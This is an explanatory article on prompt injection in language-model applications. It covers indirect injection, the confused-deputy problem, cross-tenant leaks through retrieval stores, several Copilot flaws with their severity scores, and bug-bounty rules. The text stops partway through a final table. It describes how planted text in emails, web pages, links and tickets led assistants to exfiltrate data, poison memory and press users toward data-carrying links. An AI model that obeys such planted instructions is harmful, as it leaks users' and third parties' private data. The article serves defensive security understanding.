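# Data leaks and cross-customer harm from prompt injection in language-model applications

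## How outside text becomes an instruction in a language-model application

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an instruction its operator or user did not intend. It is a security problem for language-model applications, which combine a language model with their own instructions, data sources and tools. Examples include mail assistants and search engines that answer in prose. These applications are useful because they read material on a person's behalf, but outsiders write much of that material. An outsider who puts an instruction in it may be able to make the application leak private data or act against other users of the same service.

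### One request to a workplace assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in the company's office software which delivery date a supplier has promised. The assistant's operator has already written instructions covering its job, its tone and the tools it may use, which the employee normally never sees. The model has no information about this supplier, so the application has to search for it. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" in its description of its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open, adds what it finds to the question, and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Microsoft runs security and privacy checks on the model's response before the user sees it.

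Applications often look up information in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents from which they add passages to the model's input. The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes the usual procedure. Software turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the stored passages whose vectors are closest. It then pastes those passages into a final prompt, next to the operator's instructions and the question. At least in this basic version, the software selects passages for their similarity to the question, regardless of who wrote them.

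Some assistants are agents, which choose and carry out actions over several steps. To act, the model writes a tool call, a request that software carries out, such as a search or a database query, and the software returns the result to the model. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models. The operator's instructions ask for a friendly tone and list a few functions. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a call that names the city, and the software returns "sunny" and a temperature of 20. For the next step, the application sends the model a single string containing the instructions, the question, the model's own reasoning and call, and the weather report, with markers between the parts. The model continues writing from the end of that string.

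A model's context window is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory and notes that earlier turns, including tool results, stay in it. An email that a tool fetched for the employee's first question can therefore still be there at the third, when the conversation has moved on to another topic.

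### One stream, no enforced boundary

A developer sees this input as a list of labelled messages, but the model receives it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a software library that runs language models, says "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The labels become extra tokens in that sequence and do not put the messages in separate compartments.

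Role labels do have some effect. OpenAI ranks the roles in its format for cases where instructions conflict, in the order system, developer, user, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. Under that ranking, the model should treat a supplier's email returned by a tool as information and never as an instruction. But the model follows the ranking only through a tendency, learned in training, to give some text more weight than other text, and labels alone do not guarantee that it will. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the model's input as one continuous stream and conclude that role labels are not a reliable boundary inside it.

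In SQL injection, an older flaw, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which enforce a boundary between the command and the user's input, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. Databases are designed to treat commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It has no separation between commands and data for a parameterised query to enforce, so prompt injection may never go away to the extent that SQL injection largely has.

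Model developers also work on the problem through training. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones as one of several protections. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because the model refuses. None of this contradicts David C., because a model can follow the ranking nearly every time without being guaranteed to follow it every time. According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), passing any number of trials can limit the estimate of how often a model fails, but cannot show that it never will. A service that handles enough requests should therefore expect some failures.

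### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the early examples were direct injections, in which the user types the instruction. Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described several that Riley Goodside had just posted. In one, the prompt told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained a different instruction, which the model followed. NVIDIA points out that a direct injection usually affects the person who types it, since the altered answer goes back to them.

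Indirect injection is prompt injection placed in material the application reads, such as an email or a web page, rather than typed by the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter has done nothing careless.

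Definitions of prompt injection differ. OpenAI defines it as instructions that someone places in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. This definition excludes direct injection and treats prompt injection as an attacker's act. David C defines it as a mistake by developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and then treat the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two. By his definition, a product can have the flaw for years before anyone attacks it, so a record without attacks proves little. A wider definition that covers both direct and indirect injection is more useful for tracing leaks, because the same software carries out the resulting actions in both cases.

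It also helps to distinguish how an injected instruction gets in from its payload, which is what the instruction asks for. A request to forward an invoice could arrive in an email, on a web page or in a shared document, and the same email could instead carry a request to distort a summary. A filter on incoming email does not block a request on a web page, whereas an assistant with no means of sending anything cannot forward the invoice however the request arrives. Injected instructions have also become harder to filter out. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A filter then has to detect a lie in ordinary-looking business correspondence, often without the context that would expose it.

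### What Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They argued that an application that fetches outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a fetched page comes close to running a stranger's program. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user.

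The researchers tested this on mock applications they built on OpenAI models. The applications had simple tools for search, reading web pages, email, an address book and a small memory, and every tool returned content the researchers had prepared. They also tested two real products: Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code.

In one test of Bing Chat, researchers wrote an instruction and put it in a web page on their own machine, which the assistant read through a browser sidebar. The attack could reach whatever the user said in the conversation, and the model would offer the user a link with their name built into it to carry the data out. One of the researchers played a journalist asking about the weather. The model made small talk about the journalist's work, obtained a name, and then pressed the journalist to follow the link. The model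 generated the persuasive messages itself, since the instruction had set only the goal and a general request not to raise suspicion.

Without any conversation, a mock email assistant spread a message the researchers had written. It read the message, looked up the user's contacts, and emailed the message to them. The contacts' own assistants might then read it and do the same.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes, and kept these apart from the ways of delivering the text:

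- information gathering, such as the theft of personal data or of chat sessions;
- fraud, where the assistant steers its user to a scam;
- intrusion, where an attacker gains lasting or remote control of the assistant;
- malware, including instructions that spread from one assistant to the next;
- manipulated content, such as false summaries or suppressed sources;
- loss of availability, where the assistant slows down or stops working.

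Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when the assistant read them on a web page, because its filter checked user input and not the text of the page.

The team did not measure success rates, because long conversations with a changing product are hard to score, and reported only that their instructions often worked at the first attempt. Injections against GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but were much less effective inside larger programs. The team could not get access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They planted nothing on public pages, and they reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. The models they tested are also long out of date; OpenAI says that early models would often follow planted instructions without question and that later ones are less vulnerable. The paper is therefore good evidence that the attack was possible, but not of how often it works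 now. The design of the mock applications is still relevant, because assistants with search, email and a memory were speculative when the team built them and are now ordinary products.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this sort of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

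Every part had worked as designed. But according to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

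A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. This closely describes the workplace assistant, which can open the employee's mail and files because the employee can. If the model follows an instruction in the supplier's email, the software confirms that the employee has the required permissions and proceeds. Microsoft states that Copilot only accesses data the individual user is authorised to access. This can remain true during such an attack, because the attacker is using the user's own permissions.

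The compiler's programmers could find the line of code that wrote the statistics and the line that wrote the debugging output, and give each the right authority. A model has no separate lines of code for different tasks, which makes the assistant a worse deputy than the compiler. Baig and colleagues call it a stochastic deputy because it combines three properties. It has more authority than the request needs and selects which part to use. The selection is not guaranteed to be correct, and the same input may lead to different choices. Instructions and data also reach it over a single channel. David C prefers the term "inherently confusable deputy". Both conclude that a system's safety should not rest on the model's judgment, and that designers should restrict what the model can do.

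OpenAI gives similar advice but compares the model to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The worker hears false stories all day, so the employer has the computer system cap the refunds. OpenAI is more hopeful about the long run than David C, who thinks the risk is inherent. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. This disagreement matters less for products on sale today, because both assume that some attacks will succeed.

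### Tenants and entitlements

So far the stranger has acted with the authority of one employee in one company. But much business software serves many companies from the same installation, and each customer is called a tenant. An organisation that subscribes to Microsoft 365 creates a tenant, and Microsoft describes Copilot as a shared service that works within each tenant under the signed-in user's permissions.

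An account's entitlement is the set of data or tenants it is allowed to access. An ordinary employee's entitlement covers part of one tenant, but other accounts can access much more. In the hotel data system that Baig and colleagues studied, most accounts had small entitlements, while operators of hotel portfolios could access every property they managed.

Shared services commonly enforce entitlements with a simple check, which Baig and colleagues write out formally. Let E(p) be the set of tenants that account p may access. When p requests data for tenant t, the service returns the data if t belongs to E(p) and refuses otherwise. This check stops an account from reaching outside its entitlement, but it does not verify that the person using the account wanted that particular tenant. Conventional software did not need that verification because the program's own code determined which tenant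 a request would name.

### An invented example: the help desk

A hypothetical firm sells payroll software to two hundred client companies, or tenants, including a bakery chain and a haulage company. It runs one help-desk assistant for all of them. Anyone can submit a ticket through a public web form without an account or proof of identity, because people who cannot log in also need help.

When a support worker opens a ticket, the assistant summarises it, searches a shared retrieval store of manuals and old tickets, looks up the client's records with a tool call, and drafts a reply, which can include links. Once the worker closes the ticket, the assistant saves a note on the solution to the store, where it may later retrieve the note to answer someone else's question. The support worker's account is authorised to access data for forty clients, including the bakery chain and the haulage company.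 A payroll clerk at the bakery chain can ask the same assistant questions but is authorised to access only the bakery chain's data.

One morning a ticket arrives that lists the bakery chain as the sender's employer. The support worker asks the assistant what the problem is. The context window now holds the firm's instructions, the worker's question, two old tickets, the bakery chain's account record and the text of the new ticket. The new ticket's sender isn't entitled to any of the firm's data, but the assistant is about to act on the sender's text with access to forty companies' data.

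## How leaks and cross-user harms differ from content-policy violations

A payroll clerk at the bakery chain asks the help-desk assistant why a colleague has not received her wages. The assistant looks up the record and writes, "Maria Keller's March pay went to her old bank account because her new details arrived late." The clerk runs payroll for Keller's employer, so this is a correct and useful answer. If the assistant sends the same sentence to the haulage company, the payroll firm has disclosed one tenant's data to another. If it sends the sentence to the stranger who filed the new ticket, that person knows enough about Keller to make a convincing fraudulent phone call.

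A content-policy violation is output whose content a policy forbids. A reviewer can recognise instructions for a weapon by reading them, without knowing who asked or where the text will go. Whether something is a leak depends on which data moved, where it came from and who received it. A reviewer cannot tell from the Keller sentence alone whether it is a leak, because the sentence does not show who received it.

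A content filter is a function f(x) that returns "allow" or "block" based only on the output text x, so it must treat the Keller sentence the same way in all three cases. It must either allow the leak or block the clerk's answer. Training on more texts does not help, because the information that distinguishes the cases is not in x. A check that can distinguish them also needs at least the source s and the recipient r, so it has the form g(x, s, r).

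Context also matters in judging content violations. When Microsoft decides whether to investigate a content issue, it weighs the depth of the response, whether the information is available elsewhere and the nature of the user's interaction. A filter can also recognise some private data, such as card numbers, by its form. But the main task in identifying a leak is to establish whose data the text contains, which a content reviewer never needs to do.

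Some cross-user harms send no data to the attacker. An injected instruction might make the assistant change Keller's bank details, which is another confused deputy problem, but with a write instead of a read. The tool call would be identical to the one the assistant makes when Keller reports a new account, so whether the change is legitimate or fraudulent depends on whose request it carries out.

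### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy along these lines in the paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argued that people routinely share personal information and object when it moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it. She therefore rejected equating privacy with secrecy or with control over one's information. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist but has a complaint if the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, even though the diagnosis was not a secret.

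Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the information's subject, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. In the clerk's case, Keller is the subject, the payroll firm is the sender, the clerk is the recipient, the type is pay and bank details, and the condition is that the employer needs the information to pay its staff. Sending the same details to the haulage company instead of the clerk breaks the norm. Changing only the condition also breaks it, as when the clerk looks up Keller's pay out of curiosity.

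The second change matters because an entitlement check would miss it. If an assistant fetches Keller's record because of instructions in a stranger's ticket, it passes the check but still breaks the norm. Entitlements set an outer limit on what an assistant can read, and the norms of the setting usually allow much less.

The theory is harder to turn into software than to apply to examples. Nissenbaum favours established norms unless a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better, but few norms for AI assistants are established. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a breach for an assistant to quote a forgotten shared file to a colleague who had permission to open it but would never have found it. The theory also concerns personal information, while many leaks expose source code or prices, which are not about a person. The questions about source, recipient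 and condition still apply to these leaks, but an organisation has to answer them itself.

### CoSnitch

The text itself may reveal little, as a flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2026 illustrates. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how the data-security company's researchers found the flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer edition of Microsoft's assistant. An attacker would put a prompt inside a link to Copilot's genuine website. When a signed-in user opened the link, Copilot ran the prompt immediately, as if the user had typed it. The attack could reach the user's chat history, Copilot's saved memories and any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. The data left through Copilot's ordinary ability to fetch web pages, because a page request can carry information to the server that receives it.

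In one test, Copilot retrieved the body of an email that contained a password. The request that carried data out looked like any other Copilot page fetch to network monitoring tools. Varonis also found that when a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden text on the page could write an attacker's instruction into Copilot's long-term memory, where it stayed until the user deleted it.

Varonis says the problem was "not a flaw in Gmail or OAuth" (OAuth is the standard that lets users grant one service access to another). Copilot read the users' mail with their permission, and every other component also used a permission that someone had properly given. The failure was that a stranger made the request and received the answer.

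### Who attacks, who suffers and what the model refuses

In a typical content violation, the user wants the forbidden output and usually gets it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to set aside its safety rules. The operator can respond by warning the user or closing the account. In a leak, the attacker is usually someone else, and the user is doing ordinary work. If a stranger files a support ticket containing an injection with a payroll firm, the firm has no attacker's account to close, and punishing the support worker who handles the ticket would make no sense.

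The victim is also a third party: Keller is not in the conversation and may never learn of it. A leak is complete when the data arrive, whereas someone who obtains instructions for a weapon must still act on them before anyone gets hurt, which gives a supplier or the police time to notice. Keller's employer can correct a bank record, and a user can change a stolen password, but nobody can undo the disclosure of Keller's salary.

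Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it depends on the request looking harmful. Office workers ask for things like "Find the latest invoice and include it in the reply" every day, so a useful model has to comply. When the same words arrive in a supplier's email, the model has no reason to refuse based on the wording alone. Training a model to distrust instructions in tool results addresses where the instruction came from. It would not have helped much against CoSnitch, though, because the attacker's prompt appeared in the conversation as the user's own message.

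The harm from a leak also depends on what data the application can open, whereas the harm from weapons content depends largely on what the model knows. Microsoft's content category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material covers output with information that is not readily available to the public. Leaked secrets generally were never in the model's training data but in a source the application could open, such as a mailbox. SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that Varonis disclosed earlier in 2026, could reach whatever the signed-in user could open, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

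A developer cannot measure the danger of leaks by testing a model on its own, because the danger also depends on what the application can access. A model that tends to follow planted instructions can do little damage in a translation tool with no access to private data, but a great deal in a help desk tool that has such access. A user who connects a second mailbox increases the possible loss even though the model stays the same. An operator can reduce that loss by disconnecting accounts, but cannot easily remove what a model has learned about chemistry.

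### Where the two overlap

The two categories can overlap. A planted instruction can make an assistant produce forbidden content, such as insults to its reader or false claims about an election, which is why Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated content among the harms of indirect injection. The output violates content policy, but the person harmed is a user who did not write the instruction. An output filter may well catch such an attack. Stealing data can also involve bypassing guardrails, as a jailbreak does. Varonis reports that this was necessary to exploit Reprompt, a still earlier Copilot flaw.

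Some people treat jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections as the same failure, in which the model follows the wrong instruction. In a jailbreak, it follows the user over the operator, and in an indirect injection, it follows a web page over the user. OpenAI's ranking of roles covers both cases, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This view is useful to people who train models, because a model that ranks its instructions more reliably should resist both.

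Leaks and content-policy violations can both occur because a model ranks its instructions incorrectly, but this doesn't explain every leak. In the CoSnitch attack, even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have had a strong reason to comply, because the instruction appeared to come from the user and concerned the user's own mail. The application made the mistake by accepting a prompt from a link without asking for confirmation. Leaks can also happen without injection, as when a service attaches the wrong customer's record to a legitimate question. The shared cause is a good reason to use some of the same training for both problems, but a team investigating a leak still has to find out which data went where.

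Whether a leak or a content-policy violation is worse depends on the product. Microsoft argues that indirect attacks carry a greater risk than the better-known jailbreaks because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. That is convincing for a workplace assistant, but jailbreaks would be the greater risk for a model with detailed knowledge of biology and no access to anyone's files.

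### How OWASP and the bug bounties sort them

OWASP's 2025 guidance for language-model applications puts prompt injection among the top risks, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* notes. Separate entries cover disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving an application more tools or permissions than it needs) and weaknesses in retrieval stores, including leaks between customers who share one. OWASP does not divide the list by the output-versus-flow distinction. Some entries name a cause and others a result, so a leak from the help desk could belong under all four. None of the ten entries is devoted to forbidden content as such, though misinformation has its own entry and jailbreaks appear under prompt injection.

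Companies distinguish leaks and cross-user harms from content-policy violations more sharply when they decide which reports to pay for. Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, and their rules show which failures a company treats as security problems.

Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection by its effect on other users. In its published table, an injection that lets an attacker take another user's data or act with another user's privileges is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft lists content issues, such as hate speech and instructions for weapons, separately and marks them only as in or out of scope for investigation, with no severity rating. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 and excludes content issues, although researchers can still report them through the same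 portal. The program also excludes injections with no security impact "on users other than the attacker", such as one that only reveals a researcher's own calendar to that researcher.

Microsoft applied the same exclusion to the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in a programme it ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, for participants in one hacking event.

Google's bug bounty programme for AI flaws probably pays for data theft carried out through prompt injection, but not for a bare demonstration that a model can follow planted text. When the programme launched in October 2025, Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as content-related problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Yet the programme pays up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data and up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's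 account or data, and injection is an obvious way to do either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* supports this reading, since Google counts an issue as AI-related when interaction with a generative model is an integral part of the flaw. The $30,000 in that title includes bonuses for factors such as report quality.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which previously governed these reports, stated the distinction more explicitly. They accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims, and they excluded misleading or forbidden content that researchers produce in their own sessions.

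OpenAI also pays for reports of leaks and excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but it treats leaks as a safety issue. In March, OpenAI (2026) published rules for a Safety Bug Bounty, which is for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The bounty covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions go to a separate security programme. Jailbreaks that produce rude language, or facts anyone could find with a search engine, earn nothing, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some kinds of content, such as biological risks.

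To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. This spares the company many reports about one-off oddities, but it can also exclude flaws that are worth exploiting. If an instruction works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten emails has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success.

Of the four, Anthropic most clearly separates content issues from security flaws, with a programme for each. Its May 2026 security policy covers infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and directs technical vulnerabilities elsewhere. The security policy does not mention prompt injection,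 so a researcher with an injection that steals data would have to argue that it is a flaw in the product's code and not an issue of "model content and responses". The policy's wording leaves that decision to Anthropic.

Anthropic's top award for a jailbreak is more than double Google's top award for data theft, so the payments are not a ranking of harms. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", its class for prompt injection, up to $12,000 for information disclosure, and up to $30,000 for code injection. If a report fits several classes, Microsoft pays only the highest single award, so a researcher does better to prove what leaked than to focus on how the model was manipulated.

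### Severity scores

Leaks also enter a public record system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that has no real place for content violations. Each CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw, and many records carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how hard the attack is and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter things) and availability, not on what a text says. An assistant that writes an accurate guide to making a nerve agent at a user's request damages none of the three.

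Three Copilot flaws have different scores despite their similarities. EchoLeak, which the firm Aim Security disclosed in 2025, let an outsider use text to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with no click by the victim. SearchLeak took data from the enterprise product's search through one click on a link, and CoSnitch did so from the consumer edition. In all three, an attacker could work over the network without an account or special conditions, and the loss of confidentiality was rated high. The scores differ because of the remaining inputs.

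| Flaw | Scored by | Victim must act | Scope | Integrity loss | Availability loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | no | changed | low | none | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak | NIST | no | unchanged | none | none | 7.5 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft | yes | unchanged | high | high | 8.8 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft | yes | unchanged | none | none | 6.5 |

"Scope" records whether the damage extends beyond the part of the system that has the flaw. When it does not, the score is calculated by adding a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does, then rounding the sum up to the next tenth. For SearchLeak, these numbers are 2.835 and 3.595. Their sum, 6.43, rounds up to 6.5, the score given in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

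The Next Web attributes SearchLeak's score of 6.5 to the click, but the click accounts for only part of it. Without the click, the exploitability subscore would rise to 3.887 and the overall score to 7.5, still well below the 9.0 threshold for a Critical rating in CVSS. SearchLeak would then have the same inputs that NIST, the US standards institute, chose for EchoLeak. The rest of the gap between SearchLeak's 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3 comes from Microsoft's judgment that EchoLeak had a changed scope and a low integrity loss. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists both NIST's 7.5 and Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak, a difference of 1.8 points.

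CVSS 3.1 also caps the score of a flaw that only discloses data at 8.6, even if the flaw needs no click and has a changed scope. EchoLeak scores above 9.0 only because Microsoft also rated it as causing a low loss of integrity. Since "high" is the top setting for confidentiality, a flaw that exposes an entire mailbox gets the same score whether the mailbox holds passwords or lunch invitations.

CoSnitch's severity ratings differ from SearchLeak's only in integrity and availability, both of which Microsoft rated high for CoSnitch. The integrity rating makes sense because Varonis showed that an attacker could write to Copilot's memory. The availability rating is puzzling because Varonis describes nothing that would take the service down, and Microsoft's record lists the impact as information disclosure. With availability set to "none", the formula gives a score of 8.1.

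Microsoft also assigns a severity rating in words. It rated both SearchLeak and CoSnitch Critical, although CVSS counts 6.5 as Medium and 8.8 as High. Tripwire, a security company, compared the two scales and did not assume that the same word means the same thing in both. CVSS applies one formula to technical properties, while Microsoft uses its ratings to help decide what to fix first and also considers whose data is at risk.

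Even so, the "Critical" rating does not follow from Microsoft's published table for AI systems, under which a one-click injection that takes another user's data is Important. Microsoft may have used its table for online services in general, which covers command injection, the category under which it filed both flaws. In that table, the severity of an injection depends on how sensitive the exposed data are. Customer data belong to the most sensitive class, and an injection that exposes that class is Critical. But the table's example of a Critical injection crosses into a different tenant, and its example within one tenant is Important. Microsoft describes these tables as guidelines and does not state which one it applied.

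A security team would put SearchLeak behind many routine bugs if it sorted its work by CVSS score, but at the top if it used Microsoft's severity label. Neither rating measures what a particular company stood to lose, which depends on what its employees' accounts could access.

### How long repairs took

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. Sri Lanka CERT, the country's computer emergency team, gives the same dates in its alert *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. Reprompt took about five months to fix, from August 2025 to January 2026.

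The CVE records for the other two flaws don't show how long the repairs took, because a vendor can reserve a number long after it receives a report and publish the record after it has made the repair. Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's CVE number on April 9, 2025, and published the record on June 11, 63 days later. It reserved SearchLeak's number on April 30, 2026, and published the record on June 4, 35 days later, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

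Eight months is a long time to wait for a fix to a flaw that one click could trigger. Varonis knows of no attack that used it, and Microsoft's records list neither CoSnitch nor SearchLeak as exploited. Users could not have sped up the fix, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and there was no update to install. Disconnecting a mailbox would have helped, but nobody outside the disclosure process knew that. By the time the CVE record appeared, Microsoft had already repaired the service and told customers that they needed to do nothing. Microsoft says it publishes such records for transparency.

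The systems built around CVE numbers still work as if customers had patches to install. On November 16, 2026, a widely used forecasting model estimated about a 7% chance that attackers would try to exploit EchoLeak in the next 30 days, higher than for 94% of all recorded flaws. Microsoft had published the flaw as fixed well over a year earlier.

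## What an injected instruction can read: documents, mailboxes and retrieval stores

An injected instruction can expose text already in the model's context window and text that the application will fetch in response to the model's output. The amount of text exposed depends more on how the application searches and whose permissions it uses than on the wording of the instruction.

### From a question to passages

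The software prepares for a search before anyone asks a question. It cuts the documents into passages and gives each one a vector with an embedding model, which later converts the question in the same way. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval, write the next step as

R(q, D) = Top_k({σ(E(q), E(D_i))})

Here q is the question, D is the collection, and E(D_i) is the vector of the i-th passage. The score σ measures similarity, often as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Top_k keeps the k passages with the highest scores.

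Suppose an employee asks which delivery date a supplier has promised. The retrieval system scores the supplier's confirmation 0.81, a stranger's email about deliveries 0.78, a confidential supply contract 0.74 and the canteen menu 0.12. If the system retrieves the three highest-scoring passages, the model receives them in its context window along with the employee's question and the operator's instructions, and uses all of these to produce its answer. The score ignores who wrote a passage, so the stranger's email joins two private documents in the context window because it is on the same subject.

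Sometimes the outside text comes first, as when the help-desk assistant looks up the bakery chain's record to answer a stranger's ticket. The stranger's text and the private record still end up in the same context window.

### Where the permission check sits

Most business applications also check whether the user may read a passage. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists three common ways to do this. An application can label each passage with the people allowed to read it and search only the passages the user may read. It can keep a separate index for each group of users. Or it can send every request through a gateway that checks authorisation outside the database.

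Some applications fetch the k best matches first and then remove those the user may not read. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test by Namboothiri in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of the base queries. It also worsens answers, because a user who may read only one of the five best matches gets one passage instead of five.

Filtering first is safer, but it relies on correct labels. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, some defences still leak when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong. Filters that infer confidentiality from the wording do worse than fixed rules. When users left project names out of their questions, the recall of one set of filters fell to 74.35%, so they missed about a quarter of what they should have caught.

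Database lookups need a different check from documents, because a question like "what did we pay her in March?" doesn't refer to a document whose label could be checked. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends that software outside the model check whether the user may see the person or company in question, whether the user's role or tenant may use that data source, and which fields to hide. Under such rules, a support worker might see when Maria Keller's wages were paid but not her bank details.

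An index can also retain content from a document after the document is deleted. Tran and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted.

Even if every label is right and every check runs in the right order, the stranger's email still passes, because it is in the employee's own mailbox and the employee is allowed to read it. The supply contract passes for the same reason. The check decides whether the user may read each passage, but has no rule about which passages may be combined. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, concludes that verifying the user's identity before retrieval is not enough, because a low-privilege attacker can plant an instruction in a low-classification document and the model may still follow it.

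*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which an application gives the model only material that every participant in the interaction may read, not just the person asking. When an assistant writes in a shared document, the participants are everyone with read access to it. The rule works well for meetings and shared files but is much harder to apply to a mailbox. If a stranger sends an email containing an injection and counts as a participant, the assistant can use almost nothing to answer it. If the stranger doesn't count, the rule has no effect on the injection.

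### Whose permissions set the reach

In a simple chatbot that searches once per question, an injected instruction can reach the k retrieved passages and the conversation so far. An agent can search again. If the instruction requires something outside the context window, the model can write a tool call for it, and the software will run the search with the user's permissions. The instruction can then reach everything the account can open, so the same email is a bigger problem in the finance director's inbox than in an intern's.

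In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an injected instruction can reach most of a user's work information. Microsoft lists emails, chats, documents, calendar, meetings and contacts among Copilot's sources, and Copilot combines them with the user's current context, such as the meeting the user is in. According to Microsoft, Copilot also keeps each prompt and answer in a chat history, which the user can delete. The user's permissions limit a leak to what that user can see, which is often a great deal.

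Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that companies have neglected their file permissions for years and that Copilot has merely made the neglect visible. Before such assistants, a salary spreadsheet that the whole company could open was fairly safe because nobody knew where it was. An assistant finds it in seconds, for its user or for whoever has planted an instruction. Petri is right that better-managed permissions would limit what an injection can reach, but some exposure would remain because employees need their own mail to do their jobs, and a mailbox alone can hold contracts, passwords and medical certificates.

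When a user links several accounts to an assistant, such as a private mailbox and a file store, an injected instruction that arrives through one can direct the assistant to retrieve data from the others. No single service's permission system covers the combination, because each service receives only a valid request from an application the user has approved. An employer that has restricted its own files still cannot control what is in an employee's private mailbox.

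### What the published cases exposed

The three Copilot flaws from the severity comparison, which Microsoft has fixed, show how wide this reach was in practice.

| Flaw | Who wrote the instruction | Data in reach | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | an outsider, in an email | internal files, chat histories, SharePoint content | transmission to the attacker's server |
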